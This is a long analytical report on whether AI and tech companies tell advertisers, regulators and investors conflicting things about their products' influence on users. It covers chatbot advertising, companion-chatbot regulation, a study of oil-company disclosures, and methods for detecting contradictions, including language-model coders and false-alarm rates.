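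The assurance therefore covers only one of the ways advertising could influence ChatGPT users. OpenAI has published a claim that its advertising is effective, but it has not told users that ads have no effect on their decisions. Denying any effect would be hard while selling ads, and the company's notice even presents help with discovering products as a benefit.

Outsiders could test the promise by asking ChatGPT the same questions from many accounts, some with ads and some without, and comparing the answers. *Advertising in AI Chatbots* (2026), a guide from the advertising trade association NAI, repeats OpenAI's statement that it serves ads separately from the answers but adds no evidence for it.

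### What OpenAI tells advertisers about results

OpenAI's claims to advertisers have become more specific as its tools have developed. At first, advertisers paid for each thousand times their ads appeared. In May 2026 the company added payment per click, which it said would let advertisers align spending "more directly with the actions people take". OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes another option, which optimizes for conversions, such as purchases. In one version of this option, advertisers still pay per click. According to the same page, the system selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes".

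A system that aims for purchases doesn't necessarily aim for influence. Suppose it can show an ad to one of two groups of 10,000 people:

| | Would buy without the ad | Buy with the ad | Purchases recorded | Purchases caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5.0% | 5.1% | 510 | 10 |
| Group B | 0.5% | 1.0% | 100 | 50 |

A system that maximises recorded purchases will target group A, even though the ad would cause five times as many purchases in group B. An advertiser's conversions could therefore rise while its ads changed fewer people's behaviour. This makes conversion buying good evidence of what OpenAI wants to sell, but not of how much its ads persuade people.

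The customer stories have the same weakness. In OpenAI's *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline*, a company that sells chat and video tools to software developers reports a return of about twice what it spent on ChatGPT ads between 5 June and 5 August. More than 70% of clicks on those ads became visits to its website, compared with less than 10% on the other channels it tried. Stream spent about $10,000 on each channel, so a twofold return is about $20,000, which could come from a few customers for a seller of business software. The story is evidence that ChatGPT was a better place for Stream to spend money than the alternatives, but it mentions no group of similar developers who saw no ad. Some developers who saw the ads were already looking for a chat tool and might have found Stream anyway.

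OpenAI has so far claimed less for its ads than Facebook did when it took credit for a landslide election win. Its pitch at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in 2026 was mostly about the audience. EMARKETER's *OpenAI makes its case for ChatGPT ads at Cannes Lions* reports that the company's head of ads said about 20% of questions to ChatGPT had commercial intent, and that its chief revenue officer said users were closing ads half as often as they had in February. That could mean the ads had become more relevant or that people had learned to ignore them. EMARKETER concluded that the ads were still more of an experiment than a proven way to get sales, and that OpenAI would have to prove they work to reach its goal of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030.

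Critics have also pointed to changes in what OpenAI has said about advertising. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes in *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) that Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. In December 2025, OpenAI denied that it was testing ads, weeks before it announced a test. The centre links the reversal to internal forecasts of a $14 billion loss. A company can change its plans when it needs money, so statements from different years aren't directly comparable. The December denial is easier to compare with the later announcement, but it concerned what OpenAI was doing at the time, not how ads affect users.

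### Senator Markey's questions

On 22 January 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI how they would protect users from manipulation if they put ads in chatbots, and gave them until 12 February to answer (Senator Markey's office, 2026). In his letter to OpenAI, Markey (2026) acknowledged the company's safeguards but argued that advertisers could exploit the attachments people form to chatbots. He also warned that someone who discussed a crisis with ChatGPT might later see ads based on that conversation, even if none appeared during it.

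Replies to the letters could have supplied the matched pairs missing from the public record, because a company answering about manipulation would be describing to a legislator the same system it sells to advertisers. Neither the seven companies nor the senator's office appears to have published any replies. In March, Senator Markey's office announced a bill to require privacy safeguards in chatbots and to stop companies from using manipulative tricks to keep children hooked on them.

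OpenAI did answer some of the questions indirectly. Its notice to users of 9 February came three days before the deadline:

| Markey's question to OpenAI | What OpenAI told users |
|---|---|
| Can users opt out of seeing ads? | Yes, by paying for a higher plan or, on the free plan, by accepting fewer daily messages |
| How will OpenAI keep ads out of sensitive conversations? | Ads are not eligible to appear near health, mental health or politics; no method given |
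| Will it process sensitive conversations for advertising? | No direct answer |
| Will it use conversations to personalise ads? | Yes, including past chats |
| Will paid recommendations appear in answers? | Ads are labelled and separate from the answer |
| Do commercial agreements affect training or recommendations? | A general promise that answers are independent |
| Has it tested whether recommendations mislead or manipulate? | No answer |

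OpenAI gave the most information about features that users can see and the least about training and testing. Outsiders can't observe training and testing, yet these matter most for judging whether the answers are independent.

### Other companies' chatbot ads

Google's statements come closer to directly contradicting each other, although they concern its plans. In December 2025 the trade magazine Adweek reported that Google had told advertising clients that ads would come to its Gemini chatbot in 2026. Dan Taylor, a Google vice president, publicly replied that Gemini had no ads and that there were "no current plans to change that". According to *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, another executive said in the spring that Google was not ruling ads out, and the company's chief business officer then told investors that it was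 actively considering them. Gemini was still free of ads in June 2026. The later statements make Adweek's report more plausible, but "no current plans" could have been true in December, and Adweek is the only source for the briefing to clients.

Google already sells ads in AI Mode, its conversational search service. In one pilot, brands can offer a discount when Google's AI judges that a shopper is likely to buy. Google is telling advertisers that it can predict when an offer may work, which is only indirectly a claim about influence. In February 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the company about its plans to put Gemini "across the entire shopping journey". According to MLex's *Google questioned on AI shopping features by US Senator Warren* (2026), she worried that Google and its retail partners could manipulate people into spending more.

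Microsoft has made bolder claims than Google about its chatbot ads, citing figures on Copilot's click rates. Kopp reports that the company analyses a whole conversation to choose an ad, not only the latest question. Microsoft also says that it labels ads and doesn't personalise them for children's accounts, but it doesn't deny in these statements that the ads affect people.

As of June 2026, Meta showed no ads inside conversations with Meta AI, but since December 2025 it has used those conversations to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram. It excludes topics such as health, religion and politics, and American users can't opt out. Meta could therefore accurately say that Meta AI has no ads, but users would learn little from this about whether their conversations affect the ads they see. Kopp also reports that advertisers get 18% more return when chat data is used, but that figure comes from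 a marketing agency's guide, so it can't be compared with other companies' statements as if it were Meta's own.

In February 2026, eight days before Markey's deadline, Anthropic promised in a blog post and a Super Bowl campaign to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. It wrote in the post that advertising has many good places but "a conversation with Claude is not one of them". With this promise, Anthropic answered the first of Markey's questions to the company. Without ads to sell, it has one less reason to exaggerate Claude's influence on shoppers. The promise was also marketing, since Anthropic was inviting customers to distrust a competitor that had just adopted ads.

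Anthropic's promise about conversations with Claude covers less than its wording might suggest. Kopp lists Anthropic's models among those behind Alexa for Shopping, an Amazon assistant that includes sponsored products in its responses. Amazon runs the assistant and sells the ads, so this is consistent with Anthropic's promise, but a customer could still see sponsored products while talking to a product built partly on Claude models.

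Retailers have made the clearest claims of influence. Amazon told investors that its earlier assistant, Rufus, had brought in nearly $12 billion in "incremental" annualised sales in 2025, from more than 300 million users. "Incremental" implies that Rufus caused these sales. They work out at about $40 a user a year, or a few dollars a month, so Amazon could present the same effect as large to investors and small to a regulator. Walmart reported that people who used its assistant, Sparky, placed orders about 35% larger. This is weaker evidence of influence, because people planning a large shop may be more likely to ask for help.

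Walmart has tested paid placements written into the replies of its assistant, Sparky, so a shopper who asks for a good protein powder may get a recommendation that a brand has paid for. OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers rules out this format, because the ad and the answer are the same text.

Kopp finds that seven of nine companies show ads in chatbots or use conversations to target ads, or probably do. She argues that trust and personal disclosure make even a separate, labelled ad considerably more powerful in a chatbot than on a search page. Her survey of practices is detailed, and she grades her confidence in each finding. Her argument about the ads' power has weaker support, because the click rates that Microsoft advertises can't show how many decisions the ads changed. Direct evidence of that has to come from experiments. As at the 2017 hearings, critics and advertisers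 have both found it convenient to accept the ad seller's claims about its influence.

### Chatbots for loneliness and distress

In the United States, a company's sales claims can determine which rules apply to a health product. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease, among other uses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intention from labels, advertising and what company representatives say. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act amended the definition to exclude software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease.

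The FDA's general wellness guidance, reissued in January 2026, explains how the agency treats borderline products. The agency leaves low-risk products alone if they claim only to help with matters such as relaxation, stress or sleep. A product can also mention some chronic conditions if it claims to help people live well with them through healthy habits whose benefits are widely accepted. But a claim to treat an anxiety disorder falls outside general wellness.

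A chatbot company can therefore change its legal position by changing a few words. The following claims are invented, and the FDA has not ruled on them, but its guidance suggests roughly where they would fall:

| Claim about the same chatbot | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "Helps you unwind after a hard day" | General wellness |
| "Someone to talk to when you're lonely" | Probably general wellness, since loneliness is not classed as a disease |
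| "Helps with anxiety" | Unclear, because anxiety can mean a feeling or a disorder |
| "Reduces the symptoms of depression" | Medical device |

A company that stays near the top of the table can tell a regulator that it sells a wellness product, and it may be entirely correct. The company is describing the product's legal status, much as a person might claim to be "disabled" under one statute and able to work under another. It isn't denying that the chatbot affects its users. Its statements would conflict if it advertised that the chatbot reduces depression but told the FDA that it had never intended the product for that purpose.

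Replika, a companion app made by Luka, shows how close the two accounts can be. Kopp puts its audience at about 2 million people a month and describes a subscription business based on emotional companionship. In its terms of service, Luka has said that the software is designed to improve users' mood and emotional wellbeing and that the company is not a healthcare or medical device provider, which can both be true. In January 2025, advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, that Luka's marketing went further and misrepresented research on the app's benefits. If the allegation is right, Luka made an unsupported efficacy claim, which would be a problem whatever the product's legal category.

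The maker of Woebot, a chatbot based on a standard form of psychotherapy, sought FDA authorisation to treat depression. It closed the app in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the agency's requirements. Companies that call their product a companion avoid that cost, which gives them a reason to make modest claims even if they believe the product relieves depression.

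Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personalities, presents itself as entertainment. It had about 20 million monthly users in early 2025. Users created many of the characters, and some of these claimed to be therapists, so the strongest medical claims on the service often came from the characters rather than the company's ads. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta had misleadingly marketed their chatbots as mental health tools. Character.AI answered that it tells users to treat everything a character says as fiction, and adds a warning when a character's name includes a word like "therapist". Meta said that it labels its chatbots as AI and that they are not licensed professionals.

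These answers concern what users were told, and don't address whether a lonely teenager who knows that a character is fictional might still act on its advice. In a Florida lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbot's words, as it protects films and games. The company could argue this without denying that the chatbot influenced users, since protected speech can be persuasive. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the case to proceed. The company later stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. It may have done so because it thought they were risky or because of the legal pressure.

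OpenAI has volunteered information that a company determined to deny its influence would have withheld. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Kopp calculates that this was more than a million people, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Like Facebook's 0.004%, the percentage sounds negligible without the number of users, but OpenAI had published that number too.

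### The inquiries of 2025 and 2026

Federal and state officials define these products differently. In November 2025, the FDA asked its advisers how it should regulate mental health devices based on generative AI, none of which it had yet authorised. Its authority over a chatbot depends largely on what the maker intends the product to do, so careful wording can keep a product outside that authority.

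The FTC's definition depends more on what the software does. In September 2025, the commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to report on how they test and make money from companion chatbots. In letters to chatbot companies about older users, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) quotes the order's definition of a companion as software that "can simulate human-like communication" with its user. A company can't avoid that definition by calling its product entertainment. The FTC issued the orders to gather information and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Companies' answers to such orders are not normally public.

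Utah sued Snap under the state's consumer protection law in June 2025, alleging that the company had misrepresented the safety of its platform while offering young people an experimental chatbot. In a suit of this kind, the state compares a public statement with evidence about the product, so it doesn't need a second statement that contradicts the first.

Members of Congress have mostly asked for documents and commitments. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, asked Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap for all communications related to their chatbot policies (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Senator Markey had told Meta that it was failing to address questions about its chatbots' effect on young people's mental health. Senators Britt, Schatz and colleagues asked eight companies, including Luka, to commit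 to regular disclosures about their models' capabilities and the risks to users (Senator Britt's office, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies*). Hawley's request is the most useful for finding inconsistency, because it would show what employees said before the companies settled on their public wording.

Companies can also seek to narrow a law without saying anything about influence. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. A company that argues a rule should cover companion apps but not general assistants is not claiming that the assistants have no effect. But if it also sells its assistant to customers as a trusted companion, legislators have good reason to ask why the exemption should apply.

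### What a pair of public statements can prove

Two statements can prove that a company contradicted itself if all five elements match. None of the pairs above about influence meets that standard. Facebook's statements concerned different content in different elections, OpenAI's concerned different effects, and the health chatbot companies mostly described a legal category. The pair about Gemini's ads matches better, but it is about Google's plans and relies on a magazine's account of private briefings.

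A matched pair would not show which statement was false or what anyone at the company knew. Only measuring the effect could settle which was false. Internal documents, such as those that courts and whistleblowers have brought out of Meta, can show who had which evidence when the company spoke. Investigators can use public statements to decide which documents to request, starting with the data behind Facebook's 22% and records of why the politics section was taken down.

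## Systematic comparison of documents written for different audiences

Hand-picked pairs of statements are weak evidence of how often a company contradicts itself. Researchers can get a better estimate by choosing the documents in advance and counting every relevant statement in them. Nobody appears to have done this for AI companies' claims about influence on users, but a legal scholar has done it for oil companies' claims about regulation.

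### Oil companies and the Renewable Fuel Standard

Coleman (2016), in *How Cheap Is Corporate Talk?*, tested whether oil companies give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and investors different accounts of the US Renewable Fuel Standard. The rule requires the companies to blend ethanol and other renewable fuels into the fuel they sell, in amounts the EPA sets, usually every year. A company that dislikes the rule wants the EPA to think it is ruinous and investors to think it is manageable. Coleman's method would also work for companies that sell influence.

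Coleman matched each company comment on the EPA's proposals with that company's next annual report to investors, usually a Form 10-K filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This produced 56 pairs from 36 companies, covering 2010 to 2013 and more than 10,000 pages. In nearly every case the EPA had finalised the rule before the company wrote to investors, and the final amounts were always close to the proposed ones. A company therefore couldn't explain a reassuring annual report by saying it had expected the EPA to back down.

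One coder sorted the companies' statements into 59 categories and found 739 statements about the fuel standard. Of these, 218 predicted how the standard would affect the company itself, for example that it would raise the company's costs or be impossible to comply with. Coleman counted each kind of harm or benefit once per document, so repetition within a document didn't raise a company's total. To check the categories, two people separately coded 48 passages and agreed 83.8% of the time.

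The table shows the average number of predictions per document. Each P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the audience had no effect.

| Companies | What Coleman counted | To the EPA | To investors | P (paired t-test) | P (Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 opponents of the rule | Harms to the company | 2.78 | 0.87 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 20 supporters of the rule | Benefits to the company | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.052 | 0.054 |

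Thirteen of the 16 opponents, most of them oil companies, named more harms when writing to the EPA than when writing to investors. If each company had been equally likely to name more harms to either audience, there would be only about a 1% chance of 13 or more naming more to the EPA.

The rule's supporters, mostly ethanol companies, are a useful comparison group because they wanted both regulators and investors to hear that the rule was good for their business. If comments to regulators simply contained more predictions than annual reports, the supporters should have named more benefits in their comments to the EPA. They named slightly fewer, so the format of the documents probably doesn't explain the oil companies' results.

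Coleman classified companies as opponents or supporters partly by the harms and benefits they named to the EPA, which weakens the design. A company that listed many harms in its comments was more likely to count as an opponent, which would create some gap even if the audience didn't matter. The effect is probably small, since most companies' business made their side obvious. Among the supporters, the same sorting should have pushed the numbers towards more benefits in the comments, but Coleman found the reverse.

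### Exaggeration, omission or different questions

Coleman expected few outright contradictions, because most companies are careful to rely on emphasis, ambiguity and omission instead. Shell, for example, told the EPA that the rule would "limit the supply of gasoline" unless it was changed, and urged the agency to avoid "severe economic harm". Shell's parent company told investors only that new energy policies were expanding the market for biofuels, and that it was one of the world's largest producers. Both accounts could be true if the rule hurt one part of the business and helped another.

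Coleman's other main example is weaker under the same-claim test. ConocoPhillips told investors that it had met the increased requirements so far, but it had generally supported the comments of a trade association that called the standard "infeasible". In the sentence Coleman quotes, the association was objecting to a start date of 1 January 2010. ConocoPhillips could have thought that date unworkable and still met the requirements already in force.

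Coleman's counts can't show which audience the companies misled, because Coleman did not compare what they told either one with what the rule eventually cost. The companies may have exaggerated the rule's harm in their comments to the EPA, hidden it from investors, or done some of each. In *Two Audiences, Two Stories*, a summary of the study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Coleman suggests that the exaggeration may be in the comments, because companies face no penalty for deceiving regulators but investors can sue over misleading disclosures. Robert Rosen, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, was less confident that investor lawsuits keep companies honest.

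Alternatively, the companies may have misled nobody. An annual report covers the most significant risks to the company, while a comment to a regulator can cover any cost. A rule that costs $100 million a year is worth complaining about, but it would take only 0.5% of a $20 billion annual profit. The comparison with ethanol companies doesn't rule this out, because a rule that creates demand for ethanol matters much more to a company that mainly sells ethanol.

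Wong (2017), an SEC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, made a related objection in *Puffery or Promises*. Wong accepted that some companies had told the two audiences different things, but argued that counting positive and negative statements can't show that any particular one was false or that a company had left out something it had to disclose. Another reply, *More Walk, Less Talk*, attributed the differences more to complexity and conflict inside organisations than to duplicity. Coleman's proposal that companies attach excerpts from their investor disclosures to their comments would make the differences easier to see, but regulators would still have to work out what caused them.

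The method may also be hard to repeat. In *A Bridge Too Near*, Smith (2017) called the fuel standard "unique raw material" for such a study, because the rule is annual and the same companies address the same question each time. Even so, 33 of Coleman's 56 pairs come from 2010. AI companies face no equivalent annual rule on influence, so researchers would have to gather their statements from hearings, consultations, letters and lawsuits.

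### Differences in tone and detail

Researchers can compare far more documents if they measure tone instead of claims. Tabatabaei (2025), in *Mixed Messages*, compared the press releases and earnings calls in which large US companies announced their quarterly results between 2006 and 2023. The call typically came about 30 minutes after the release. Tabatabaei scored each by counting positive and negative words from a financial dictionary:

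Tone = (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words)

The score runs from −1 to +1, and Tabatabaei called an announcement inconsistent if one document scored above zero and the other below. In the second quarter of 2013, Amazon's press release scored +0.28 and its call −0.55. On the call, managers forecast a possible operating loss, which the release omitted, and did not mention the new products and partnerships the release described.

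Tabatabaei argues that managers deliberately give inconsistent messages in the release and the call to slow the market's reaction to bad news. After inconsistent announcements, companies' share prices drifted down over about two months relative to those of companies whose release and call were both negative. Insiders sold more shares in the days after these announcements, and operating income and sales tended to be weaker in the next quarter. These patterns fit a deliberate strategy, but managers who sincerely disagreed about a struggling business might also send mixed messages before a bad quarter.

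To estimate how much inconsistency arises by accident, Tabatabaei had a language model write press releases for 1,891 announcements. Only 8.9% of these clashed in tone with the call, compared with 68.3% of the companies' own releases. This comparison is less decisive than it looks because the model may have worked from the call and so copied its tone, whereas a company's communications staff write a release for a different purpose.

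The cut-off at zero also means that scores of +0.01 and −0.01 count as inconsistent, while +0.9 and +0.1 don't, even though they are further apart. More importantly for claims about influence, both documents go to investors, and tone doesn't reliably show whether two claims conflict. "Our ads reliably raise sales by 2%" and "our ads may unfortunately raise sales by 2%" differ in tone but agree on the effect.

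Regulators can compare documents without scoring them. In September 2021, SEC staff published a sample letter on climate disclosure asking companies why their corporate social responsibility reports contained more detail than their SEC filings. Staff were asking for an explanation rather than accusing companies of wrongdoing, since a filing needs to include only what matters to investors. A regulator could similarly ask an AI company why its sales page includes a figure for lift when its regulatory submission does not.

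### What companies disclose about AI

Several recent studies count what companies write about AI, but they don't compare what the same company tells different audiences. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual 10-K filings from over 7,000 US companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In the latest year, 26% mentioned AI in the risk section but not in the business description, and 7% mentioned it only in the business description. Both sections address investors, so comparing them can't show whether a company describes AI differently to customers and regulators.

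The same researchers read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed technology firms. The companies often blamed misuse by other people for AI's risks to society and rarely acknowledged their own part in building the systems. A company following this pattern could warn investors that outsiders may use its AI to manipulate people without saying whether its own product does.

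Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, examined 33,064 filings from companies that had belonged to the S&P 500 between 2017 and 2025. Passages about AI rose from 29 per 100 filings in 2017–2022 to 185 in 2023–2025. Passages describing AI the company was using rose more slowly, from about 8 to 25, so their share of the total fell from 26% to 13%. Most of the growth was in general or unclear statements, which can include legitimate warnings about risk, so the falling share doesn't mean that companies were bluffing.

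The broadest collection of documents is in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which coded 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100 companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risks, and only 6 acknowledged that people might trust AI too much or rely on it unsafely, the category closest to influence on users. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only 2 acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals. Several developers of the most capable systems were missing from the sample because they were not publicly listed at the time.

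Saeri and colleagues pooled each company's documents to see whether the company acknowledged a risk in any of them. Their data are public, so someone could sort the documents by audience and check whether companies acknowledge a risk in an ethics statement but omit it from the annual report. This would be a quick first test, but it would reveal omissions more easily than contradictions.

Studies of "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI, compare companies' statements with their actions rather than with other statements. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) describes research by Li that used AI-related jobs as a sign of how much a company had invested. The advantage of this approach is that evidence of what a company did can help show that a claim was false. But a company's hiring doesn't show whether its chatbot changes what users buy or believe.

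The closest thing to a paired study about AI is *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026), which uses responses to the European Commission's consultation on its AI Act. It covers 348 companies, public bodies, campaign groups and others that both answered survey questions about AI and submitted a written text. A language model scored how much concern each text expressed about safety, rights and explainability. Relative to the rest of the sample, business associations expressed about one standard deviation more concern in their texts than in their survey answers, while public authorities expressed less.

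That pattern might reflect tailoring, since the texts were more visible to the public. But both the survey responses and the texts went to the Commission. In the survey, respondents reported how concerned they were about safety, whereas the model classified whether the text discussed safety risks. A trade association's lawyer who isn't very worried about safety might still write about it at length because the law requires companies to manage it.

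### Designing a study of AI companies

A study of AI companies' claims about influence would list the companies, dates and types of document to include before anyone checked the documents for contradictions. Documents for customers would include sales pages, case studies and presentations, and those for regulators and legislators would include consultation responses, testimony and answers to letters. The study should also include promotional images and videos, because *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* warns that a company can be restrained in its text and exaggerate in its graphics.

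Researchers would need the date of every statement and a copy of the page as it appeared then. Companies revise and delete web pages, as Facebook did with its section of political success stories, so today's website is an incomplete record. Web archives store dated copies of many pages, but they miss some and rarely include material behind a login. If archives hold more deleted sales pages than deleted policy pages, the sample will be skewed, so a study should report how many pages of each type it recovered.

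The next step is to reduce each statement to a short record. Here is an invented example about a chatbot's ads:

| Element | Sales page | Submission to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| System | Ads in the chatbot | Ads in the chatbot |
| Effect | Purchases of advertised products | Purchases of advertised products |
| Population | US adults who saw an ad | All US adult users |
| Period | March | March |
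| Size | 20% lift | No more than 3% lift |
| Certainty | "Proven" | "Our best estimate" |

Researchers use the first four elements to check whether the statements are about the same thing, then compare the last two. This pair fails that check because the statements describe different populations. If one in ten users saw an ad and the others bought at the same underlying rate, a 20% lift among those who saw it would be a 2% lift among all users, which is consistent with the submission. Without the record, a reader would probably notice only the 20% and the 3%.

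Requiring a match on every element will leave few pairs, so the study should also count claims that have no counterpart. Most of Coleman's evidence was of this kind, since oil companies told the EPA about harms that they didn't mention to investors. An omission is most informative when the second audience asked a direct question, as when a senator asks whether ads change what users buy and the company answers without the lift figure it gives advertisers.

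The coders who judge whether two statements conflict should not know which audience each was for. Otherwise, a coder who expects companies to play down their influence to regulators may find what they expect. Coleman describes no attempt to hide the audience from the coder, which would have been difficult with a 10-K. Coders should judge the short records, written in neutral language by people who take no part in the judging, because a phrase like "high-intent shoppers" can reveal that a statement came from a sales page even after names and headings are removed. Coders can also guess the audience afterwards, and if they are right much more than half the time, it was not successfully hidden.

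At least two coders should judge every pair, and the study should report more than how often they agree. If conflicts are rare, coders can agree on almost everything without being able to recognise one. Two coders who each flagged a random 5% of pairs would agree 90.5% of the time, mostly because both had said "no conflict". A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

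The random coders would score zero. Coders who flagged the same share of pairs but agreed 97% of the time would score (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.68. Correcting for chance can change which category appears more reliable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' coders agreed more often about reputational risks (95.5%) than about legal risks (90%), but kappa was lower for reputational risks (0.75) than for legal risks (0.80).

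Once the coders have agreed on the conflicts, the researchers can reveal which audience each document was written for and test whether more conflicts favour the company than chance would produce. They also need a comparison case like Coleman's ethanol companies, where the speaker has no reason to vary its account. For example, an AI company wants both customers and regulators to believe that its chatbot refuses to help with fraud. If its statements about fraud differ as often and in the same direction as its statements about influence, ordinary differences between sales and regulatory writing are a more likely explanation than motive.

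*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) cites research that found inflated AI claims clustered just before companies issued shares. Researchers could similarly check whether an AI company's accounts of its systems' influence become less consistent across audiences when it launches an advertising product.

### Language models as coders

A large study could involve hundreds of thousands of sentences, and researchers increasingly use language models to sort them. Karasan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to classify 26,279 passages by whether they described AI that a company was already using. The model classified each passage three times, and a passage counted only if at least two of the three results agreed and relied on overlapping text.

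Karasan then compared the model's answers with human annotations of 1,000 passages:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the passages the model flagged that really described AI in use | 80.6% |
| Recall | Share of the passages describing AI in use that the model flagged | 56.6% |
| Specificity | Share of the other passages that the model correctly left alone | 97.3% |

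The model flagged 3,049 passages, about 590 of them wrongly, and missed nearly 1,900 that it should have flagged. Precision fell below the 85% minimum that Karasan had set in advance for using the raw results, so the published figures include a correction. Each passage that people checked represents similar passages that they didn't check, so if they checked one in 30 passages of a certain kind, each one the model missed adds 30 to the estimated total. The correction raised the share of passages describing AI in use from 11.6% to 16.5%.

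Karasan acknowledges that even these accuracy figures may be too high, because the annotated passages also helped to refine the model's instructions. An AI-assisted review also changed some of the human annotations. Newer and larger models would probably do better, but researchers would still have to check them against people on the same task. Karasan's model only had to classify single passages. Judging whether two statements conflict is harder, because the model has to detect that one document uses "users" to mean everyone and the other uses it to mean only people who saw an ad.

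Repeating the model's judgments doesn't solve this problem. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina ran a much larger Qwen model five times on the same consultation texts and got almost identical scores, with a reliability above 0.99 out of 1. But those scores correlated only weakly with the same respondents' survey answers (0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability). The model was consistently measuring something different from what the survey measured. In the same way, a model could reliably detect that a sales page is more enthusiastic than a regulatory submission and report that difference in tone as a contradiction.

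Saeri and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used a language model to screen nearly 14,000 search results and code passages, but people made the final choice of documents and checked every judgment about whether a company had acknowledged a risk. A study of conflicting claims could also use a model to find candidate passages for people to read.

### The false-alarm problem

A detector that is right most of the time can still produce mostly false accusations if real conflicts are rare. Suppose a study has 1,000 pairs of statements, of which 50 truly conflict. The detector flags 90% of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs:

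- True alarms = 50 × 0.90 = 45
- False alarms = 950 × 0.05 = 47.5, or about 48
- Share of alarms that are true = 45 / (45 + 47.5) = 49%

A flagged pair is therefore slightly more likely to be innocent than to be a real conflict. The result depends heavily on how common conflicts are, even if the detector stays the same:

| True conflicts in 1,000 pairs | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
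|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | About 48 | 49% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

The detector also distorts the overall rate. In the main example it flags about 93 pairs, so a careless report would say that AI companies contradicted themselves in 9% of cases when the true figure is 5%. If researchers know the detector's error rates, they can correct this:

True rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 5%

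This correction fixes the total but doesn't identify which companies made conflicting statements. Reviewers have to read the flagged pairs to find out, which is much less work than reading all 1,000. If they confirm 90% of the real conflicts among those pairs and wrongly confirm 5% of the false positives, they will have about 41 real conflicts and 2 mistakes. Their results will be worse if they tend to make the same errors as the detector, for instance by overlooking that two statements describe different populations.

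The detector also misses five conflicts among the roughly 907 pairs it doesn't flag. A random check of 200 of those pairs would contain about one missed conflict on average. About a third of the time it would contain none, and researchers could easily conclude that the detector had missed nothing.

False alarms are most damaging when researchers try to show motive, because they may lean in one direction. Sales writing is more confident than regulatory writing, so a detector that reacts to tone rather than substance will mostly flag pairs in which the company seems to claim more to customers. Suppose that 23 of the 45 real conflicts favour the company, about half, as expected by chance, but 43 of the 48 false alarms do. Then 66 of the 93 flagged pairs, or 71%, would seem to favour it, and a statistical test would wrongly rule out chance. Researchers should therefore test for motive using only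 conflicts that people have confirmed without knowing which audience each document was written for.

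## Internal documents produced in court and by whistleblowers

Internal documents can sometimes show what people at a company believed when it made a public statement. If researchers tell an executive in March that a feature makes people lose control of their use of the product, and the executive denies it in April, ignorance is not a good explanation for the denial. The document must predate the statement and have reached the speaker or someone who approved the wording. Even then, it doesn't establish that the statement was false, because a company's researchers can be wrong about its products.

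Meta is the best-documented case because leaks, a whistleblower and several lawsuits have made its internal documents public. Its executives mostly deny that Facebook and Instagram are addictive. That denial is about how much people use the apps, so it doesn't conflict with Meta's claims to advertisers about sales. But the two are connected, because Meta can only show ads to people who are using its apps.

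### The 2017 leak

In May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked document that two Facebook executives in Australia had prepared for an advertiser. They wrote that Facebook could work out from posts and photos when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "a failure". Their figures covered 6.4 million people, including 1.9 million high school students.

Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. It said that a researcher had analyzed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. It also admitted that the work had bypassed its normal research review.

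The document and the denial could both be accurate, since the executives claimed to detect moods and the company denied selling ads aimed at those moods. The leak is also weak evidence that the software worked, because the executives were making a sales pitch and had a reason to exaggerate, as Facebook did when it published its political success stories. But they evidently thought an advertiser would want to know when teenagers felt insecure.

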